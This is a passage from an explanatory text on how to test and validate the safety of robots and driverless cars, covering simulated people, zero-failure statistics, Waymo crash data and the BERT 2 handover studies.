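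Uber had also removed two safeguards that did not depend on this operator's attention. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second person in each car. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

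### Simulated people

In all 20 of Volvo's variations, the pedestrian walked in a straight line at constant speed. That is reasonable for reconstructing a crash, but a real pedestrian who notices a braking car may stop, run or turn back. Anyone who tests a robot on simulated people must decide what to base those people's behaviour on.

The most direct way is to give the simulated person reasons to act. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) does this for a robot that helps a person assemble a table. The person asks for a table leg, and the robot should release it only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is holding it. The simulated person is an *agent*, a program with beliefs, goals and plans. When the testers change a belief, for example about how many legs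 to request or whether the person is getting bored, the agent follows a different plan and the robot faces a different situation.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues selected 130 of 32,768 possible abstract tests, about 0.4%, and turned them into 138 simulated runs. The robot never released a leg when a sensor indicated that the person wasn't ready, and it failed to release one in time in only one run. In 12 runs, however, it broke the rule against closing its hand when the person was too close. This result is useful because it exposed a real design fault before anyone could be hurt. The proposed remedy is to track the person's hand and stop the gripper.

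The study by Araiza-Illan and colleagues doesn't establish that such agents find more faults than random testing does. In the 30 random tests used for comparison, the simulated person never asked for a leg, so most of the rules never applied. The team also chose by hand which of the agents' beliefs to vary. The simulated person gets bored because a tester has set that belief, not in response to a slow robot. Each run lasts at most five minutes, which is too short for anyone to form a habit.

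Another approach is to look for the most dangerous thing a person could do, whether or not it is likely. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) explains that random trials are often a poor way to find hazards, because there are too many possible behaviours and few of them lead to harm. In its proof of concept, an optimisation algorithm steered a simulated worker towards high-risk behaviour and found hazards in an industrial robot cell. Related work has used Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used in game-playing programs, which concentrates on the most promising sequences of moves. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) argues that simulation is better suited to finding hazards this way than more abstract models, which leave out details such as human motion and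 collisions.

This kind of search is the best answer so far to the problem of cautious newcomers. The algorithm does not favour typical behaviour, so it can find what a careless veteran might do even if no veteran has done it yet. But it can use only the movements that the human model allows. It also does not estimate how often real workers would behave in the ways it finds, which designers need to know to decide which hazards to fix first.

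A third option is to learn the human model automatically, in a form small enough for a proof. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) tried this for a driver following another car in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*. Their algorithm repeatedly presented the driver with one of four gaps to the car in front, measured in seconds, and recorded how the driver accelerated or braked. It used these responses to build a model with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and gap. A second program constructed a controller that leaves the driver alone, gives a hint or brakes, depending on the danger. The controller guarantees that the following car never reaches the car in front before the trip ends.

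This is assume-guarantee reasoning with a learned assumption, which is a rather crude model of a human driver. The driver that answered the questions was a program built on a psychological theory of how people perceive and decide, so the 13-state model simplifies something already simplified. The model is also deterministic, so in the same state and with the same gap, the driver always does the same thing. Hajnorouzi and colleagues say that the guarantee holds only if the human behaves as the model does. They propose to feed any failures back into the learning process but have not yet done so in their case study, and they acknowledge that tests with real people are still necessary.

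The newest of these efforts, *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests vision-language-action models. It uses a language model to write scenarios and a motion generator to animate the people in them. The simulated person plays one of three roles: an instructor who points or demonstrates, a collaborator who works with the robot, or an intruder who disrupts the task. Liu and colleagues tested three models on 13 tasks, after training them on 50 examples of each. The best success rates were 53% with instructors, 50% with collaborators and 10% with intruders. When an intruder interfered, the robots often carried on with their original plan.

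These low scores are convincing evidence that the robots can't yet cope with interference, but a high score would be weaker evidence that they can, because the intruders don't respond to the robot. Liu and colleagues fixed the disruptions in advance so that every model faced the same ones, which makes the comparison fair but removes the mutual influence between person and robot that makes testing difficult. The selection of scenarios may also have made the simulated people more orderly than real ones. Only 786 of 2,000 generated movement sequences passed the checks, and one reason for rejecting a sequence was that its events came in the wrong order, although real people often do things in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues warn that simulated people lack the variability and ambiguity of real ones, and that nobody should treat the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation.

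The simulated people were still useful for training. A physical robot arm trained on 20 real demonstrations per task succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts. Training it on simulated interactions first raised that to 13.

### Tests that nobody may run

Real people would supply much of what simulated people lack, but experimenters can't put them in real danger. No ethics committee would let a team close a gripper on a volunteer's fingers to measure how quickly people pull back. This is one reason simulation dominates the field, along with cost and speed. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing, of which 43 focus on simulation and 13 on real-world tests.

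Two tests that followed the Tempe crash had the same limit, because neither combined a real person with a realistic speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course at the original speed, with a standard Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. But the dummy could not glance over its shoulder at the car, as the woman did about a second before she died. The police used an officer with a bicycle to find out how far away a driver could see her, but they drove at 5 mph.

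Researchers can run experiments with volunteers if the robot is slow and soft and the tea is lukewarm, and they can learn a lot about how people reach and when they get impatient. But volunteers know someone is watching and have usually just heard a safety briefing, so they are likely to behave like the cautious newcomers of the first week. To observe careless behaviour around a dangerous robot, an experimenter would have to wait for the volunteers to become careless and then leave them at risk.

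If nobody can run the dangerous trials in a laboratory, the first ones happen in ordinary use and involve people who never agreed to take part, like the woman in Tempe. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing on public roads and to include a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. It also recommended that a group of experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit.

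## How many trials would show that a robot is safe enough?

A team that can't test every situation can still treat its tests as a sample and estimate how often the robot fails. The estimate includes failures from causes that nobody listed, provided those causes turn up as often in the tests as they do in use. But serious failures should be rare, and learning much about rare events takes a very large sample.

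### What a clean record can show

Suppose the tea robot completes n handovers without scalding anyone. If every handover has the same probability p of causing a scald, and the handovers are independent, the probability of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^n.

The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a run this clean less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

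p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

A robot that fails one time in eight could therefore still complete 20 handovers without a failure. The 95% means that a team that always calculates its limit this way will set it too low at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that this robot's failure rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the trials.

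To show that the robot scalds someone less than once in a million handovers, the team needs about 3 million trials without a scald. One robot doing 200 handovers a day would take 41 years to complete them, and a thousand robots would take 15 days. One in a million is a reasonable target, because at that rate a million home robots each handing over four cups a day would cause four scalds a day.

A robot that only just meets the target will probably fail this test. If its true rate is just under one in a million, it has about a 95% chance of scalding someone at least once in 3 million handovers. To have a 90% chance of finishing without a scald, it would need a true rate of about one in 28 million. The team can plan a longer test that allows for one scald, but that test would need about 4.7 million handovers to support the same claim.

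### Fifteen days with a thousand robots

The 15-day test would still require people to take 3 million cups. If the true rate were one scald in 100,000 cups, a full test would scald about 30 people. The team could use lukewarm water, but it would then be counting spills and would need another way to work out how many would have caused scalds.

The handovers are also far from independent. A thousand robots with the same software share its faults, and 200 handovers a day to the same few people are largely repeats. Fifteen days in July include no winter sunlight and are too short to show whether people might become careless after three months. The pace is also unrealistic for homes, where a thousand robots handing over four cups a day each would need 750 days to complete the same number of handovers.

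Differences between homes matter even more. Suppose the robot scalds someone once in every 1,000 handovers in homes with a very low armchair, and never in other homes. If one home in 1,000 has such a chair, the average across all homes is one scald per million handovers. But at four handovers a day, the person in the low chair can still expect a scald about every 250 days.

When the danger depends on the home like this, it makes more sense to count homes than handovers. If the team tests the robot in a random sample of a thousand homes and finds no scalds, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.3%. The robot could still regularly hurt someone in up to three homes in every thousand, and handing over more cups in the same homes wouldn't lower that limit.

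### The limits of testing aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers took over flight controls. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

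The same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testers would wait more than a million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Because a single failure is weak evidence, testers in one of their examples need three failures to be reasonably protected against a wrong verdict, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

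Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how much the failure rate drops as testers find and fix bugs. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program separately and combine the versions' outputs by voting. This would work very well if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is similar to the problem with the thousand tea robots, although these programs weren't copies of one another.

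Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion at all and sees no failures for a time t₀, the probability of no failures for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀ this is one half, so 1,000 hours without a failure give only even odds of another 1,000. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. An observer with a strong prior belief can manage with less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system has even odds of lasting a million hours needs to have believed nearly that before the test began.

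Fixing bugs brings smaller and smaller gains in reliability. In a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

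A manufacturer's good reputation isn't enough to show that a new robot is safe. If ten out of ten earlier products met their targets, an observer with no other information should put the probability that the next one will too at 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance that it falls short, even if the new product is similar to the old ones.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, still "highly recommends" statistical testing for validating software at the strictest safety level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. But it also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

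### 271 million driverless miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

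Injuries are common enough that the test can be much shorter. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula requires about 4 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock also note that the mathematics makes safety harder to measure as cars become safer.

The exact mileage needed depends on the claim and the statistical method. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists published estimates from 5 to 30 billion miles for showing various improvements over human drivers. It criticises them for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The broad conclusion is less sensitive to the method. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin complains that Kalra and Paddock overlooked both 1993 papers, but he agrees with their result and expects a Bayesian calculation to give much the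 same one (Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

Large fleets have since made the mileage attainable. The figures that Waymo publishes for its five main areas add up to about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, which is 55 fewer, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, which is 357 fewer. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) adds a figure of 841 fewer crashes with any injury. Dividing each difference by its percentage gives the approximate counts:

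| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,025 | about 185 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, but the difference is much too large to be luck. If the human benchmark is right, three crashes are consistent with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%.

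In an independent study of roughly 50 million Waymo miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found a lower crash rate. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Together, these figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate.

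Waymo's results are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even driving that far without a death would fall just short of their threshold. Waymo's count of serious crashes also combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't provide the death count that the calculation needs. The national rate isn't quite the right benchmark either, because it covers rural roads and motorcycles as well as city streets.

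A record of zero crashes is weak evidence of safety when few crashes were expected. Waymo (2026) reported no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no such crashes over that distance about 30% of the time.

The average may not hold in other places either. Analysts in a Quartz report (2026) raise the limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Even among the cities in the insurers' study, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Someone who knew only the Phoenix and Los Angeles figures would probably have overestimated the reduction in San Francisco.

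The choice of human benchmark is also open to dispute. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that human crash rates vary with many factors and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering comparison. He adds that a good average can hide negligent driving, or a shift of risk from one group of people to another. For example, a fleet that protected its passengers at the expense of cyclists could still improve the overall safety record.

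Waymo also gathered its evidence by driving among the public. At the 4 million miles a week it now reports, its fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but only because thousands of its cars are already on the road. The new mileage doesn't change Kalra and Paddock's main point that test-driving can't provide this evidence before release.

### Ten trials in robot learning

Most robot researchers work with far smaller samples. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning-based methods for multi-fingered robot hands. Of these, 89 were tested on a physical robot, but the papers for 19 of those 89 don't give the number of trials. Among the 39 papers that give a number for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15.

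If a robot succeeds in 8 out of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 49% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, it still runs from 71% to 87%. Comparing two methods is harder because both success rates are uncertain. With 20 trials each, two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points are statistically indistinguishable, so many published improvements could be due to luck.

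A team at the Toyota Research Institute warned in 2025 of a significant risk that many robotics papers measure statistical noise. The team ran 50 physical trials per task for each system under each condition. Abuelsamen proposes about 100 trials for a single success rate, which narrows the interval to roughly ten percentage points either side. To compare two systems, he suggests testing both from the same 57 starting positions, which would usually reveal a 20-point difference. Under this protocol, which he hasn't yet tried, comparing two systems on three tasks, including objects they haven't seen before, would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours not counting repairs.

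Abuelsamen makes a point about unfamiliar objects that also applies to the low armchairs. Testing 20 objects five times each gives 100 trials, but they count as roughly 20 for estimating how the robot will do with other objects.

Small samples are understandable because real attempts take up time, equipment and human supervision, and a failure may damage something, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI*. Small samples are also enough to show that a robot isn't ready. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested five general-purpose robot models on 120 simulated household tasks, and the best of them succeeded in 28% of attempts. A few trials would be enough to show that this model shouldn't handle hot tea, and large samples become necessary only when robots rarely fail.

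The robot in the earlier example from Rachman and colleagues makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right. To show with 95% confidence that a robot is at least 99% reliable, testers need 299 trials without a mistake, about 30 times the most common sample size in Abuelsamen's survey. To show that a robot making 10,000 movements a day makes no more than one mistake a day, they would need about 30,000 movements without a mistake. Ten trials without a mistake would show, with the same confidence, only that it makes no more than about 2,600 mistakes a day.

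### Ways to manage with fewer trials

Engineers have evidence about the robot beyond its test record. They may have analysed the design, proved parts of it correct or used a mechanism that has worked for years. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this evidence with test results while assuming as little as possible about everything else.

For the tea robot, suppose the engineers have a confidence c, based on the design alone, that it will never scald anyone. They make the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining probability, which is that the true rate lies only just above the target p. That is the unacceptable robot most likely to get through the test. After n clean handovers, their confidence that the robot meets the target is

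c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n).

Suppose the target is one in a million and the required confidence is 95%. A prior confidence of 50% hardly helps, because the team still needs about 2.9 million clean handovers. A prior confidence of 90% reduces that to about 750,000. A prior confidence of 95% already meets the requirement without any testing, which is a reason to be suspicious of a prior that high.

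The method is only as good as the evidence for c. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that good development practice is evidence that a system may be free of faults, so using it to support a value of c is reasonable. But they complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that claims, based on expensive analyses, that accidents are extremely improbable are often wrong. A c of 90% might be justified for a simple mechanical lid, but it is hard to see where such a number would come from for a large neural network.

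*Sequential tests* save trials by letting the team stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Abuelsamen cites work by Snyder and others that also replaced pass-or-fail results with scores for partial progress. In one comparison, this took 18 trials to establish a difference that would have taken 80 with pass-or-fail results. The team needs intervals designed for repeated checking. If it recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every trial and stopped when the result looked good, each check would add another chance of being misled by luck.

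For rare injuries, sequential testing mostly helps to reject bad robots early. If the tea robot scalds one person in 10,000, a team that stops at the first scald will stop after about 10,000 handovers on average, which spares many people the risk of further trials. Sequential testing hardly shortens the testing of a good robot, because no stopping rule makes a short run without injuries as informative as a long one. Adding simulated trials can also somewhat reduce the number of real trials needed if the simulation is accurate enough.

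*Near misses* are more promising because they happen more often. In the earlier example, the tea robot lets go too early once in 1,000 handovers. A force sensor could detect every early release, so a team could estimate the rate from tens of thousands of handovers instead of millions. But to convert that rate into a spill rate, the team has to know how often people catch the cup, which changes as they get used to the robot.

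Waymo's figures show how far off such a conversion can be. Human drivers would have about 58 serious-injury crashes for every 435 in which an airbag deploys. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 78 airbag crashes predicts about ten serious ones, but the actual count is about three. The conversion overestimated the harm in this case, but a robot that behaves differently from people could just as well have few minor accidents and a disproportionate number of serious ones.

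### When the software changes

All of these calculations assume that p stays the same throughout the test. An update can change p, and the earlier trials then no longer apply to the current robot. Koopman's first objection to mileage calculations is that every software update, and every change in the surroundings, may invalidate the experience gathered before it.

Suppose the thousand tea robots get new software every week. Each version completes at most 1.4 million handovers, so a week without a scald gives an upper limit of about two scalds per million handovers. Even if the fleet ran for ten years without hurting anyone, no single version's record would meet the original target.

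The same arithmetic applies to cars. If Waymo changed its driving software weekly, each version would cover about 4 million miles. Human drivers would average slightly less than one serious-injury crash over that distance, so a version that was no safer than a human driver would still have about a 40% chance of going the whole week without one. The 271 million miles are good evidence about the company's series of versions, but weaker evidence about the current one.

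Earlier trials can still count after an update. If the new version only changes the robot's voice, the old handovers remain good evidence about the gripper. But the test count can't show that the change leaves the gripper unaffected, so somebody has to show it with an argument about the design. Repairs need such an argument too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only another long period without failures can rule this out by observation.

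The argument is especially hard to make for robots controlled by neural networks. Retraining can change millions of numerical weights at once, and there is no clear boundary between the part that recognises a cup and the part that decides when to let go. Gao and colleagues therefore treat retrained weights as a candidate that engineers must validate before release. If the robot retrains every night on that day's data, each version has only one day's record. With 200 handovers in a day, even a record with no failures can't rule out a failure rate of 1.5%.

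## How much can simulation and mathematical proof add?

When a robot gets new software every night, there is little time to collect real-world evidence about each version. But a computer can search a small model of a handover in seconds and run several hundred simulated handovers before morning. How much this helps depends on how well the model or simulator matches the real robot and person. The best evidence on this comes from a robot called BERT 2. Researchers in Bristol and Liverpool examined one of its tasks using mathematical proof, simulation and tests with volunteers, and at first got three different answers.

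### Checking every run of a small model

Before a computer can check the 18-state model of the tea handover, engineers have to define its *transitions*, the steps that lead from one state to the next. A simple set could be:

- At the start, the robot is carrying the cup, the gripper is closed and the hand is absent.
- In each step, the hand can stay as it is or move one stage up or down the scale from absent to touching to holding.
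- A robot that is carrying the cup can start to offer it at any step.
- If the robot is offering the cup and the hand is holding it, the gripper opens in the next step, and the run ends. Otherwise the robot can go on offering or withdraw with the gripper closed.

The property to check is that the hand is holding the cup whenever the gripper is open:

G (open → holding)

Model checking, the automated search introduced earlier, shows that the model can reach 11 of the 18 states, and one of them breaks the rule. The program then reports a shortest route to that state as a counterexample:

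| Step | Robot | Gripper | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | carrying | closed | absent |
| 1 | offering | closed | touching |
| 2 | offering | closed | holding |
| 3 | offering | open | touching |

The hand was holding the cup when the robot started to let go, but it loosened its grip while the gripper was opening. Waiting longer before opening the gripper wouldn't help, because the hand can loosen in any step. If the engineers assume that the hand keeps hold until the gripper has opened, as in the earlier assume-guarantee example, the bad state disappears and the rule holds in the remaining ten states.

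By contrast, a counterexample to a liveness property has to go on for ever. In this model, the robot can keep offering the cup while the hand stays absent, so the search finds a loop in which the tea never arrives.

Each new component multiplies the number of possible states. Three sensors with two readings each would turn 18 states into 144. A clock that counts tenths of a second up to 100 seconds would make that 144,000, and a coarse grid of 1,000 hand positions would make it 144 million. The model can't reach all of these combinations, but the search still soon becomes too large, a problem known as *state explosion*. Engineers therefore leave details out of the model. If they leave out the possibility that the cup slips from the gripper, no proof about the model can show whether the real cup will slip.

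### Steering a simulation towards untested cases

A simulator can include slipping cups and run the robot's real control software, but it tries only one sequence of events at a time. Testers therefore have to choose the sequences well. *Coverage-driven testing*, a method from chip design, does this with four components:

- The *test generator* produces a list of actions for the simulated person, such as starting the robot, waiting two seconds and looking at the object.
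- The *driver* carries out these actions in the simulator at the right moments.
- The *checker* records whether the robot met each requirement, broke it or never reached a situation where it applied.
- The *coverage collector* keeps track of which requirements, situations and lines of code the tests have exercised, so that testers can aim the next tests at the gaps.

In *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2016) applied this method to BERT 2, a humanoid torso with two arms. As in the table-leg simulation described earlier, the robot should release an object only if its sensors detect the person's gaze, hand and pull. The team generated 100 tests by choosing the person's actions at random, and another 100 in which the person always activated the robot but otherwise acted at random. None of the 200 reached the point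 where the robot should have released the object.

Random tests rarely complete a handover because the person has to do several things in the right order. If a handover took five actions and the generator picked each from a list of ten, only one test in 100,000 would contain the right sequence.

The team then used model checking to generate tests. They gave the model checker a small model of the handover and a goal, such as the release of the object. It returned a run that met the goal, much as it would return a counterexample, and the person's actions in that run became the test. Four such tests were enough to trigger every check. In one, the robot hit the person while its hand was moving faster than the limit of 250 mm per second.

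Random tests still found things that the others missed. In two of the first 100, the robot closed its hand when the person's hand was too close, which it never did in the constrained or model-based tests. Araiza-Illan and colleagues also listed 20 combinations of human behaviour and robot response that working software should be able to reach. A new set of 100 random tests reached only seven of them, while 340 model-based tests reached 18. The model-based tests missed two combinations in which the person didn't follow the procedure, either never starting the robot or starting it and then failing to confirm. The random tests had covered both.

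### Three answers about one handover

*A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2019) compares simulation with proof and with real trials. In the task, a robot called BERT 2 helps a person assemble a table. The person starts the robot, which picks up an object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person answers, looks at the object and pulls gently. The robot lets go if all three sensor conditions are met within a time limit, and otherwise keeps hold.

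The team set two alternative targets for the share of successful handovers, 95% for a factory and 60% for a research prototype. They also wrote seven other requirements on timing, speed and the person's readiness.

For the proof, they used PRISM, a *probabilistic* model checker. It calculates how likely a property is to hold, instead of only whether it always does. Their model took about 300 lines of code and had nine parts, including the person, the robot, the sensors and a clock. In PRISM's notation, the factory target becomes

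P (F successful) ≥ 0.95,

which means that the probability of eventually reaching a successful handover is at least 95%. The team had no measurements of the sensors yet, so they assumed that each would be right 95% of the time. They also assumed a person who never got distracted and did everything correctly.

The five estimates came out in this order:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First model | 99.9995% |
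| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Volunteers, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Adjusted simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Revised model | 88.0% |

The first model's figure was so high because the robot could keep rereading its sensors for up to 100 seconds. If each of three sensors is right 95% of the time, all three are right in about 86% of readings. Six independent attempts would all fail in only about one in 119,000 handovers.

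In the first simulation, the robot dropped the object in about a fifth of the runs, a failure the model didn't allow for. The team then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, and it dropped the object three times. The simulation had shown a real kind of failure, but at a much higher rate, partly because the team had left some physical properties at their default values. Chur and colleagues list friction, material deformation and sensor noise among the things that simulators tend to get wrong.

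Ten volunteers practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and then did ten handovers each. Of the 12 failures, two were dropped objects. In seven cases the robot didn't sense the person's pull, and in three it lost track of the object. The recordings showed that the missed pulls were gentler than the others.

Webster and colleagues used these results to adjust the simulator. They entered more realistic physical properties, added tracking errors at the measured rate and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error. The simulated success rate rose to 87.8%.

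The model needed a different correction. When the team entered the measured sensor error rates, it still gave a success rate of almost 100%. They had measured how often a sensor failed per handover, but the model applied that rate to each reading and let the robot try again. They changed it so that each sensor got only one reading, and then added dropped objects and a software crash that had turned up in simulation. The revised result is the product of four probabilities, that the robot senses the pull, locates the hand, keeps hold of the object and doesn't crash:

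0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

### How much the agreement is worth

The final agreement adds little to the evidence from the volunteers. The team had adjusted both the simulator and the model to fit the trials, so both were likely to give results near 88%. Three of the four numbers in the product come from those same 100 handovers, and multiplying them is simple arithmetic. An independent check would have required new volunteers.

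The study gives the average of the three methods as 87.9%, plus or minus 0.1. That margin describes how closely the methods agree, and the true success rate is much less certain. With 88 successes in 100 handovers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%. Each volunteer succeeded in between six and ten of ten handovers. Treating the ten people as the sample, instead of the 100 handovers, widens the interval to roughly 78% to 98%. The robot missed the factory target in these trials but might meet it with different people.

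The disagreements between the three methods were more useful because they showed that the model left out dropped objects, the simulator simulated too many drops, and the team had misapplied its sensor data. No single method would have revealed all three problems.

Simulation also revealed a fault that the volunteers never encountered. In one of the 500 runs, the control software crashed because it couldn't connect to the motion planner in time and had no instructions for that case. If this happens once in 500 handovers, a trial of 100 has an 82% chance of missing it. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the crash may be specific to the simulation, where the computer had a different workload. The fault is still worth fixing, because a robot whose software stops halfway through a handover could be dangerous.

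### What all three methods missed

The team also checked the other seven requirements, but did not try to make the methods agree on them. The table shows how often the robot met each one in the cases where it applied.

| Requirement | Revised model | Simulation | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hold if the person isn't ready | 100% | 53 of 53 | never applied |
| Let go if the person is ready | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
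| Decide within the time limit | 100% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Always release, refuse or time out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Don't close the hand when the person is too close | not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Start at restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Stay below 250 mm per second within 10 cm of the person | not modelled | never applied | 90 of 90 |

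The first row matters most for a robot with hot tea, but its perfect scores mean very little because none of the methods tested what happens when the sensors indicate that an unready person is ready. In the model, the person always behaved correctly and the sensors never made that mistake. The simulated person was ready in all 500 runs, so the sensors were wrong in the 53 cases where they indicated otherwise. The volunteers were also ready every time.

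The simulation's perfect score in the second row has a similar cause. Its checker counted the person as ready only if the sensors indicated it, which hid every sensor error. In the trials, the team judged readiness from what people did, and the robot failed ten times.

The last row shows a gap in the simulation, where the person never came within 10 cm of the robot, although real people often did. The rule about closing the hand also has a perfect score, but the random tests by Araiza-Illan and colleagues had produced two violations with a less cooperative person.

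The speed problem at the start is the most convincing result in the table because it showed up in two quite different kinds of test. The robot broke the limit in 13% of simulated runs and 20% of real ones, apparently depending on the position from which it reset its arm. The team recommended a speed limit for the reset. The model could not have revealed the problem because it contained no speeds or distances.

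### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A team that adjusts a simulator to fit its real trials can't use the same trials to check it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use the real trials to measure the simulator's error instead. They run some trials twice, once on the robot and once in simulation with the same object and starting position, and then run many more in simulation only. Their estimate of the real average is

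average of all simulated trials + (real average − simulated average in the paired trials).

Suppose 2,000 simulated tea handovers had a success rate of 93%, and 60 handovers run both in reality and in simulation succeeded 90% of the time in reality and 95% in simulation. The estimated real success rate would be 93 + (90 − 95) = 88%. The method also produces a confidence interval for the average, which a poor simulator makes wider but not invalid. The interval is valid only if the tested situations are a random sample of the ones the team cares about.

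Simulation can modestly reduce the number of real trials needed. Adding 700 simulated trials to 60 paired trials of a robot arm picking up toy kitchen items narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Getting the same precision from real trials alone would have taken about a third more of them. For a second control program, the method saved just over 20% of the real trials. When Badithela and colleagues left out that program's hardest starting position, the correlation between real and simulated results dropped to about −0.05, and simulation no longer helped.

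Adding more simulated trials soon stops narrowing the interval, because the correction still depends on the 60 pairs. This limits what the method can show about injuries. Suppose a team sees no scalds in 60 paired handovers or in a million further simulated ones. By the zero-failure formula, the scald rate could still be as high as 4.9% given the 60 real handovers. The simulated handovers can't lower that limit unless the team has some other reason to believe that the simulator predicts scalds accurately.

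### Video models that predict success

Building a physics simulator of every user's kitchen would take a lot of work. A learned *world model* may avoid this. It is a neural network that takes a camera image and a series of robot movements and generates a video of what would happen next. Researchers can use these videos to compare *policies*, the programs that choose a robot's movements.

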